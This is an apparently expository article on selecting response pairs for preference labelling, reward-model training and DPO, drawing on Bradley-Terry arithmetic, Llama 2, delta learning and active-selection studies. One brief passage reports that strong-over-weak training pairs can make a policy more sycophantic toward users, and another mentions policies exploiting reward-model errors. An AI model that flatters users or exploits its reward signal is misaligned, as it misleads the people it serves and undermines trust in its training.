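After sampling several responses to a prompt, a team has to choose two to compare. The most useful pairs have a quality gap that is neither very small nor very large. If the two responses are almost equally good, the label is close to random, and if one is far better, the label is reliable but the team could have predicted it without paying an annotator. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the most useful gap.

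### How much one label can teach

Statisticians measure how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. Suppose response A has a reward Δ higher than response B, so that people pick A with probability p = σ(Δ). Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to Δ is y − p. The Fisher information is the average of this slope squared:

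p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that a label provides about the reward difference between two responses is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, so a label is most informative about that difference when the two responses have equal reward.

A reward model has to score other responses too, so it needs to learn which features people value and how much. Suppose the only feature that matters is the number of factual errors. A has D fewer errors than B, and each error costs w in reward, so Δ = wD. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to w is (y − p)D, and the information about w is

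p(1 − p)D².

A larger D makes the effect of w easier to see, but it also pushes p towards 1, which makes the label predictable. The table shows the result when w = 1. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate w with a standard error of 0.1.

| Fewer errors in A (D) | People pick A | Information about the reward difference | Information about w | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
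| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 | 240 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 | 250 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 | 1,130 |

The peak is near D = 2.4, where about 92% of people pick A. If each error mattered half as much, the best D would double, but about 92% of people would still pick A. Two annotators would agree on such a pair about 85% of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so by this measure typical pairs are closer in quality than they should be.

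The calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, that reward depends linearly on a single feature, and that the team already has a rough estimate of w. It also assumes that annotators never answer carelessly. If they choose at random on 5% of pairs, the peak moves to about 2.1 and the information at D = 4 falls from 0.283 to 0.112. A single careless label on a very clear pair is misleading because fitting it pulls w toward values that make the obviously worse answer more likely to win.

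The most restrictive assumption is that the responses differ in only one feature. Suppose friendliness matters as much as accuracy, and A is 2.4 units more accurate while B is 2.4 units friendlier. People are evenly split, yet if the weight on friendliness is known, the label's information about the weight on accuracy is 0.25 × 2.4² = 1.44, more than three times the maximum when the responses differ only in accuracy. The label gives information about how people trade one feature against the other, but not about the sum of the two weights. A tie can therefore be valuable when the two answers are very different, but not when they are near-duplicates.

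Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same formula to the last layer of a reward model, replacing D with the difference between the two responses' features. They recommend pairs that differ widely in their features but only moderately in reward. In their experiments with a simulated labeller, a rule that weighed both considerations beat picking the closest pairs and also beat active methods that seek the largest gaps.

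### Llama 2's four grades of preference

Llama 2's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues used these ratings to break down the accuracy of their reward models. The helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell steadily as the two responses became more alike:

| Annotator's rating | Final model | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
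|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

On the closest pairs, the model was barely more accurate than guessing. Some of this error is unavoidable, because annotators also agreed less often on these pairs. The safety model's accuracy fell even more steeply on safety pairs, from 94.3% to 55.3%.

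The last three columns come from a test of a change to the loss. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike, so the team subtracted a margin m that depended on the rating:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The small version of the margin m was 1 for pairs rated "significantly better" and 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the progressively weaker ratings. The large version used 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the chosen response's score leads by 1. Without a margin, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.27, so the lead grows slowly. A margin of 1 raises the magnitude to 0.50 and a margin of 3 raises it to 0.88, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until the lead is well above the margin.

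The gain was about half a point overall and came mostly from the clearer pairs. The large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and the team warned that this could affect PPO because reinforcement learning is sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta dropped the margin for the next generation because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its benefit had diminished as the data grew.

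Touvron and colleagues think accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy. This is plausible, since the policy loses fifteen times as much reward when the reward model reverses a pair with a gap of 3 as when it reverses one with a gap of 0.2. But they didn't test it, and it doesn't follow that the clearest pairs are the best ones to label, because a reward model might get them right after learning from closer pairs.

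Clear pairs also became scarcer as Llama 2-Chat improved. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models writing two answers of equally high quality. By the arithmetic above, it takes 44 labels on pairs with a gap of 0.2 to provide as much information about w as one label at the peak. With several features, the loss of information may be much smaller, provided the answers still differ in content. But a team that keeps showing annotators two random samples will tend to learn less from each label as its policy improves, and may need to draw more candidates to find a pair worth comparing.

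### Choosing from a large pool of samples

DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so the best quality gap may differ from the best gap for training a reward model. Many teams sample responses from the policy and pair the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest, as in the *AIPO* experiments. This gives the widest gap in score available, and the gap widens as they sample more responses.

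Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the pool from 5 responses per prompt to 200, using two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. As the pool grew, the trained models' results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell, even though the best of 200 responses is better than the best of 5.

To find out why, the researchers calculated the average and standard deviation of the 200 scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained each of the four models separately on each kind of pair, which gave 84 policies.

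The most reliable combination paired a chosen response two standard deviations above the average with a rejected one two below. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points better than using the highest and lowest responses. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the average gave only 34.6%. With the rejected response fixed at two standard deviations below the average, results improved as the chosen response got better.

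A gap can evidently be too small, but the lowest-scoring response in a large pool also makes a poor rejected example. Among the combinations whose loss curves Xiao and colleagues compared, training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss. It did not produce the best policy, and they take this as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 samples is probably broken in some unusual way, so learning to avoid it does little to improve the answers the policy normally writes. Or it may be an ordinary answer that the reward model has badly underrated.

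They instead take the rejected response as the lowest-scoring of five random responses, and the chosen one from the whole pool. With this rule, results generally improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200. They describe the lowest of five as approximating two standard deviations below the average, but if scores follow a bell curve, it is only about 1.2 below. The rejected response's exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the pool's lowest extreme.

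Using a big pool of samples helped only modestly. With 400 samples per prompt, the new rule reached 49.1% and the old one 42.0%. Other researchers had already reached 48.2% with the old rule and only five samples, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. All these results also depend on using a reward model's scores as a proxy for quality.

### A strong model's answer over a weak one's

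A team can create a quality gap without scoring any responses by having a stronger model write every chosen response and a weaker model write every rejected one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether this works even when both models are worse than the policy being trained. Their hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta") even if neither response is worth imitating.

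In a small experiment on style, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, while using pairs with three headings in both answers barely changed the average. The policy had learned the direction "more headings" and went far beyond the number in any training example. This also shows the danger of using pairs that differ in a way nobody wants the policy to exaggerate.

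A realistic test reused the prompts from Tulu 3's preference data but replaced the original responses, which came from a pool that included much larger models, with answers from two small models in Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family. The 3-billion-parameter model's answer was always marked as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. GPT-4o's judgments matched this crude rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training Tulu 3 8B SFT on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Training it to imitate responses from Qwen models no stronger than itself brought no gain.

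Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses on a five-point scale. Wider average gaps went with better results up to about 0.55 points. Beyond that, results levelled off but did not get worse. Two cases broke the pattern:

- With the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers chosen over the 0.5-billion-parameter model's, the policy gained less than the gap predicted, probably because the chosen answers were much worse than its own.
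- With the 72-billion-parameter model's answers chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, the policy ended up worse than it started.

In the second case, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when the rejected answers are much better than anything the policy writes, because DPO then teaches the policy to avoid good behaviour. The usefulness of a pair therefore depends on how good both responses are relative to the policy's own, as well as on the gap between them.

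The researchers also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. They represent the truth, the policy and the two "teachers" as directions in space and measure each one's quality by the cosine of its angle with the truth: a₀ for the policy, a₁ for the stronger teacher and a₂ for the weaker one. Training pushes the policy towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker, so any mistakes they share cancel out. Given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the policy improves with high probability if

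(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the teachers' remaining mistakes line up with the policy's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. The condition contains only the difference between the teachers' quality, so both can be worse than the policy. But the factor 1 − a₀² falls from 0.75 to 0.19 as the policy's quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests that a better policy has less to gain from the same two teachers. Nor are language models' mistakes always unrelated, especially if the models learned from similar data.

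The developers of the open Olmo 3 models soon used the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), their technical report, calls high contrast between the two responses critical for improvement with DPO. The developers combined strong-over-weak pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model, and deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses in the judged pairs. The two kinds of data improved different benchmarks, so using both worked best. Both kinds also had an unwanted difference in length. Before filtering, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs of each kind.

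*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on answers from a single pair of Qwen3 models. The model's average benchmark result changed by less than 1% with the prompts designed for it. The success with an 8-billion-parameter policy may therefore not carry over to every model and pairing.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that strong-over-weak pairs like those used for Olmo 3 can make a policy more likely to agree with users, even when the prompts are unrelated to agreement. A policy learns every consistent difference between the two source models, including those unrelated to quality. For the same reason, reward models trained on fixed strong-weak pairs tend to perform poorly.

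### The gap or the better response

A wider gap could help because the rejected response is worse or because the chosen one is better. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's scores to control the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from the same Tulu model as Geng and colleagues and took responses from UltraFeedback. The win rates are again from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

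| What changed | What stayed about the same | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses | Large gap | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Better chosen responses | Small gap | 21.3% | 28.4% |
| Wider gap | Better set of chosen responses | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Wider gap | Slightly weaker set of chosen responses | 28.4% | 29.2% |

Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. In a separate test, the team always used the best available response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response over four levels of quality. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response, the win rate ranged from 25.8% to 36.5%. The effect on other benchmarks was smaller. At the large gap, better chosen responses added about three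 points on general knowledge and on following instructions, and less than one on school mathematics.

Pan and colleagues support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently:

π(y|x) ∝ [π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x)]^(1/β) × π₀(y|x).

Here π_chosen and π_rejected denote how often a response appears in the data as the chosen one and as the rejected one. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that it would be unreasonable to expect the policy to become much better than those responses.

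The formula doesn't quite imply this. Suppose the number of headings follows a bell curve of the same width in the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the starting policy, with averages of 3, 2 and 6. The formula then gives a new average of 6 + (3 − 2)/β, or 16 when β is 0.1. That is well above the chosen average of 3, in line with the jump that Geng and colleagues saw. Chosen and rejected averages of 30 and 29 would give the same result, so in this example only the gap between them matters.

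Quality has many dimensions, though, unlike a count of headings, and a policy can extend a pattern more easily than it can gain knowledge or skills that no example contains. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. The proof treats every response separately, so it doesn't account for a neural network's ability to generalise from similar examples.

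These results conflict less with Geng and colleagues' than they appear to. Geng and colleagues also found that much weaker chosen responses reduced the gain, and that the benefit of better chosen responses faded once those responses were as good as the policy's own. UltraFeedback includes answers from old, weak models, so many of Pan and colleagues' low-quality chosen responses may have been below that level. Their "small" gaps may also have been in the range where Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap no longer helps. The two teams measured quality on different scales, so neither explanation can be checked directly.

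Better chosen responses don't always produce a better policy when the prompts stay the same and the source models change. The Qwen 3B answers had an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen responses in the original Tulu data, yet the policy trained on the Qwen answers did better even on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1 to 32.8. Traits of these particular source models may explain part of this result.

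The results of Xiao and colleagues fit with both sets of findings. Improving the chosen response helped, a very small quality gap between the two responses hurt, and beyond a certain point, making the rejected response worse brought no further gain. At the extreme, performance declined in their experiments but plateaued in those of Geng and colleagues. This may be because the worst of 200 samples is an outlier, while even a very small model's typical answer is coherent. For DPO, the evidence favours a chosen response at least as good as the policy usually writes, and a rejected response that is clearly worse but still resembles a mistake the policy might make.

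### What makes a pair hard

Researchers often advise teams either to seek out "hard" pairs or to throw them away. The advice seems contradictory partly because the word has several meanings. Take two answers to the question about the blue sky:

- In a **close call**, both answers are correct and clear, and people have no strong preference.
- With a **noisy label**, one answer is much better, but the annotator misses the error in the other, or clicks carelessly.
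- The **model gets the pair wrong** when people reliably prefer the short, correct answer but the model gives the long, friendly one a higher score.

Pairs of similar answers that are hard to rank are rarely worth labelling. Noisy labels should be fixed with better annotation, while reliable labels on pairs the model ranks wrongly are exactly what it should be trained on. The loss on a single pair isn't enough to tell these cases apart. It is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally and 2.13 when it scores the rejected response higher by 2, and in the second case either the model or the annotator could be wrong.

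Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that hard pairs should be discarded. They split a dataset in half, trained a policy with DPO on one half, and measured its loss on each pair in the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the whole procedure three times. The pairs with the highest loss were largely the same from run to run, so difficulty measured this way is not just an artifact of one training run.

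Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The same was true of the easier 60% of a smaller, cleaner dataset. The full method, which also presents the pairs from easy to hard, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, and little came from the order.

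To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in the smaller dataset. Performance didn't recover, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. This result rules out most of those labels being backwards, but not close calls or random noise, because random labels are still random after they are reversed.

The better evidence comes from varying the size of the model. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. If the extra pairs had contained only noise, the larger model should have gained little from them. Some pairs therefore seem to be hard because a small model can't learn the distinction, and a team may want to keep those pairs for a larger model.

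Discarding high-loss pairs is riskier if the data contain a shortcut. In the earlier example of a large and a small model, the reward model gets the small model's 20 wins wrong, so those pairs have the highest loss. Removing them would leave only labels that fit the shortcut. Gao and colleagues measured improvement with automatic judges on general prompts, which might not reveal this kind of damage.

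Noisy labels can also look like close calls. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference is large but annotators struggle to see it. He multiplies the true reward difference by an attention factor b, so that people pick the better response with probability q = σ(bΔ). The information in one label about the reward difference becomes

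b²q(1 − q).

With full attention, b is 1 and the formula is the same as the one at the start of the section. With b = 0.2, a large difference of 4 shrinks to 0.8, and only 69% of annotators pick the better response. If b is 0, votes split evenly and the label carries no information about quality, however many annotators take part. An even split can therefore come from inattention even when one response is better, so a rule that collects more labels for the pairs with the closest votes may waste those labels.

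Differences in attention can even make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three responses and C the worst. A's advantage is subtle, so it beats both B and C only 60% of the time. C's fault is obvious next to B, so B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if annotators make 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128 times. When all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins, so it puts B first, and collecting more of the same labels would only increase the statistical confidence in that wrong order.

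This suggests that favouring clear pairs risks filling the data mostly with the differences that annotators spot most easily, such as a broken answer or an ignored instruction. Subtle factual errors would look like ties and drop out. Llama 2's ratings have the same limitation, because "negligibly better / unsure" covers both annotators who saw no difference and those who couldn't tell which response was better.

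A team can test for hidden differences by taking a sample of the pairs with evenly split votes and giving annotators more time or the means to check facts. If the votes then move clearly to one side, the two responses were not close in quality. The time annotators take to decide might also help show how far apart two responses are. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, while a single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Comparing long answers is a very different task, and a slow decision may just mean a long text, so a team would need to test this signal on preference data.

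*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping pairs with a small quality gap and changing how the policy trains on them. Before discarding any pairs, a team can have new annotators judge a sample of the pairs with the highest loss. If the new annotators mostly agree with the original labels, the high loss comes from the model's errors, and those pairs are among the most valuable in the collection.

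## Picking pairs by the reward model's uncertainty

The most useful quality gap depends on the responses' true rewards, but before labeling, a team has only its reward model's estimates. Active selection also considers how wrong those estimates might be. One or more models generate many candidates for a prompt, the reward model estimates each candidate's reward and a margin of error, and a rule picks the pair whose label should be most informative. The annotator's choice then updates the reward model, changing its estimates for later prompts.

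### Disagreement within an ensemble

A single reward model's prediction can't show how much evidence supports it. If the model gives response A a 50% chance of beating B, its training data may include many similar pairs on which people were evenly split, or no similar pairs at all. An ensemble of several reward models, trained on the same labels but from different random starting parameters, can distinguish these cases. The models' predictions tend to agree where the labels determine the probability and to differ elsewhere.

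Suppose all ten members of an ensemble predict 50% for one pair, while for another pair five members predict 90% and five predict 10%. Both averages are 50%, but the variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. Either label fits all ten members equally well on the first pair, but contradicts the predictions of five members on the second.

Paul Christiano and colleagues used this idea before it was applied to language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), they trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. They sampled many pairs of clips, had each reward model in an ensemble predict which clip people would prefer, and asked people about the pairs where the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to the expected value of a label's information,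 and found that it worsened results in some tasks.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes their variance as a count of votes: if a fraction q of the members predict that A wins, the variance is q(1 − q). With five members at 51% and five at 49%, this gives the highest possible value, 0.25, even though all ten agree that the pair is nearly a tie. The paper also considers expected information gain, which avoids the problem:

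H(average p) − average of H(p).

Here p is one member's predicted probability, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures in bits how unpredictable the label is. The gain is 0 bits when every member predicts 50%, 0.0003 bits for the split between 51% and 49%, and 0.53 bits for the split between 90% and 10%. The variance of the members' probabilities, rather than of their votes, ranks the three cases in the same order and is simpler to compute.

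Later work on simulated control was more favorable to the method. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) chose all its queries by disagreement because disagreement had most reliably led to the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling methods.

### One choice among three candidates

Let r be the ensemble's average reward for a response and s the standard deviation across its members. The response's plausible range runs from r − cs to r + cs, where the constant c sets how wide the range is. The main selection rules are:

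- **Largest variance** picks the pair with the highest Var[σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))] across the members k. A close relative, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest plausible range for the predicted preference.
- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** draws a random reward for each response from its plausible range and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different response comes out on top.
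- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the highest σ([r(A) + cs(A)] − [r(B) − cs(B)]), which is the most optimistic chance that A beats B.

Largest variance favours pairs the ensemble is uncertain about, DTS favours good responses, and DRTS and DeltaUCB favour pairs with a wide gap in reward. Suppose the ensemble has scored three answers to the question about the blue sky. A has an average reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, B has 1.6 and 0.4, and C, which is written as a poem, has −0.5 and 1.5. With c = 1, the plausible ranges are 1.6 to 2.4 for A, 1.2 to 2.0 for B and −2.0 to 1.0 for C. The variances in the table assume that the members' scores for each answer follow independent bell curves.

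| Pair | Estimated gap | Variance of the predicted preference | Most optimistic chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.016 | 76.9% |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0.028 | 98.8% |
| B and C | 2.1 | 0.037 | 98.2% |

Largest variance picks B and C, because the ensemble's reward estimates for the poem (C) are very uncertain and B's lead over it is less certain than A's. DTS always picks A and B, because C's highest plausible reward is below B's lowest. DeltaUCB picks A and C. DRTS always takes C as the worse response, and pairs it with A about seven times in eight and with B otherwise.

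If the annotator prefers C, the poem, to B, the members that gave C a very low reward have made the largest errors, so training changes them the most. C's average reward rises, its spread probably shrinks, and the same rule may pick a different pair next time. If the annotator prefers B, the estimates change less, because most members already gave B the higher reward.

### Google DeepMind's four collection methods

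Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting labels, with the same 200,000 training prompts and simulated labeller. The labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It converted the difference between two responses' scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled the label from it, so close pairs received noisy labels, as they would from people.

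| Method | Model that writes the responses | Pair that gets a label | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Two random samples | From scratch, every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Two of sixteen samples, at random | After every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy | The two of sixteen with the largest variance | After every 64 labels |

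For the last method, the team added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the 9-billion-parameter reward model. The networks all take the same internal representation of the response as input, so they increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. The members' scores therefore differ at first and converge only where training on the labels brings them together. For each prompt, the ensemble scores all sixteen responses, and the method compares the 120 possible pairs.

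Asghari and colleagues measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often the labeller preferred its answers to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided method reached a win rate that the offline method needed 200,000 labels to match.

That tenfold saving is only partly due to choosing pairs by uncertainty, because the offline method also lacked fresh responses and continuous updates. The comparison with the online method is a fairer test of the selection rule, since that method also drew sixteen samples from the current policy but picked two at random. The uncertainty-guided method still did better, though the team published this result only as curves and gave no number for the labels saved. The two methods also differed in the last part of the reward model, but the team says giving the other methods the same design did not improve them.

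With continuous updating, each policy update raises or lowers a response's probability according to its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to this difference, which makes every update slightly more favourable to the response.

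The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion offline labels. The team got this figure by fitting each method's win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants, and extending the curves. One million is five times the number of training prompts, and one billion is 5,000 times. Small errors in b matter a great deal over such distances. If b were 0.2, reaching a 90% win rate would take about 3,100a labels, and if it were 0.18, about 7,600a. The tenfold saving is a measurement, at least with a simulated labeller, while the thousandfold one is a forecast.

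The variance rule avoids near-duplicate pairs without a separate filter, because each member of the ensemble gives the two responses similar scores. In the experiment, one prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Thirty source models and a judging model

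*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Thirty open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answered every prompt. The judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, rated responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average in each pair became the chosen one.

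The team estimated rewards and their uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, and retrained these networks after every 64 prompts. The zero point of each network's scores is arbitrary, so the scores could drift apart and suggest disagreement even when the networks predicted the same preferences. The team therefore added a term to the loss that keeps each network's scores centred on zero. Rules that use the uncertainty of single responses need this term, but the variance rule doesn't, because it uses the difference between two scores, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

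After a rule had picked a pair for every prompt, the team used the resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on four policy benchmarks. The table shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 and the policy's gain on the four-benchmark average. The last two columns give the judge's average ratings of the responses in the pairs.

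| Selection rule | Reward model gain | DPO gain | Chosen rating | Rejected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.278 | 0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax (pure uncertainty) | 0.297 | 0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| DTS | 0.224 | 0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best and worst of all 30, rated by the judge | 0.318 | 0.111 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
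| Fixed strong and weak Qwen models | 0.100 | 0.137 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 or 0.008 on the DPO average. By that standard, choosing pairs by uncertainty alone was no better than choosing them at random for training the reward model, and clearly worse for DPO. DTS did badly on both. It found excellent responses, as it is designed to, but paired them with responses that were nearly as good.

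The two gap-seeking rules did well on both, and they needed only two ratings per prompt, whereas finding the best and worst responses in the whole pool needed 30. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Fixed pairs from a strong and a weak model, the method behind the Delta Learning Hypothesis, gave the highest DPO average but the worst reward model, perhaps because the label could be predicted from which model wrote each response.

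The lead in reward modelling is less certain than the table suggests. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The team had tuned the selection settings separately for reward modelling and for DPO, which may explain part of the drop. The DPO gains held up much better, at 0.101 for DeltaUCB and 0.114 for DRTS.

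Results were similar on three other sets of prompts. Averaged over all four sets, the reward model gains were 0.283 for random pairs, 0.287 for InfoMax and 0.319 for DeltaUCB, while the DPO gains were 0.043, 0.016 and 0.109. Much of DeltaUCB's lead in DPO gains comes from AlpacaEval 2, where scores moved far more than on the other three benchmarks. Without that benchmark, the DPO gains on UltraFeedback prompts were 0.036 for random pairs, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.083 for DRTS, and DRTS came out slightly ahead of the fixed Qwen pairs.

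The choice of models in the pool mattered at least as much as the rule for picking pairs. With DRTS, the DPO gain was 0.112 for the full pool, 0.090 for the five largest and five smallest models, and 0.017 for the fifteen largest. If every response is good, no pair has the wide quality gap that a rule like DRTS is designed to select.

### Why uncertainty helped in only one of the two

The main results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against an offline method that differed from theirs in several ways, while Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules using the same pool, prompts and judge. But in Google DeepMind's experiment, choosing pairs by uncertainty also beat choosing them at random from the same policy's samples, and four differences between the studies could explain that.

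The source of the candidates is probably one of the most important factors. At Google DeepMind, all sixteen responses came from the policy in training, so any response the ensemble was uncertain about was one the policy might produce again. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, none of the 30 models was the policy in training. InfoMax chose small, older models disproportionately often because their quality varied unpredictably. Labels on their responses reduced the ensemble's uncertainty, but mostly about text that the trained policy would seldom produce.

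The studies also used the labels differently. Google DeepMind used its labels to train a reward model, then used that model to choose further pairs for training the policy, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. Uncertain pairs could be used to train the reward model, and pairs with a wide gap to train the policy. With DPO, the same pairs have to serve both purposes. The preferred responses in InfoMax's pairs had an average rating of 3.67, against 4.52 for random pairs, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that weak preferred responses limit what DPO can achieve. This would explain why InfoMax did much worse than random pairs in DPO but not in reward modelling.

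Picking pairs by uncertainty has another advantage when the policy is updated continuously. When Google DeepMind's policy moved towards a kind of response the reward model had little data on, the ensemble's disagreement revealed this within a batch or two, before the policy could exploit the error for long. Melikidze and colleagues updated their ensemble just as often, but chose from a fixed set of candidates. They then discarded the ensemble and trained a new reward model from a different base, and the pairs one model is uncertain about may not be the most useful for training another.

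Label noise may also be a factor, though neither study tested this. Google DeepMind's labeller often picked the worse response in a close pair. The variance rule avoids labelling pairs whose responses every member scores about the same, which random selection can't do. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always picked the response it rated higher, so close pairs did less harm there.

Fresh responses from the policy are not enough to make active selection clearly better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the two in online DPO with the same budget for each, and found random pairs hard to beat. Its active selection rule filtered candidates first by the policy's uncertainty and then by reward margin. *CoAct* (2026) describes the earlier method that inspired such rules, which keeps the prompts on which the policy's output is least predictable, then the pairs whose predicted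 preference is least certain. A single model's prediction near 50% could just as easily come from a close call as from a gap in the model's knowledge, so a rule like this can use labels on ties.

The training algorithm also changes the ranking of the rules. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, random pairs gave a gain of 0.166, close to the 0.181 of DRTS. The most direct way to tell these explanations apart would be to run Google DeepMind's loop with a gap-seeking rule and *ActiveUltraFeedback* with samples from the policy in training.

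### Uncertainty that could change a decision

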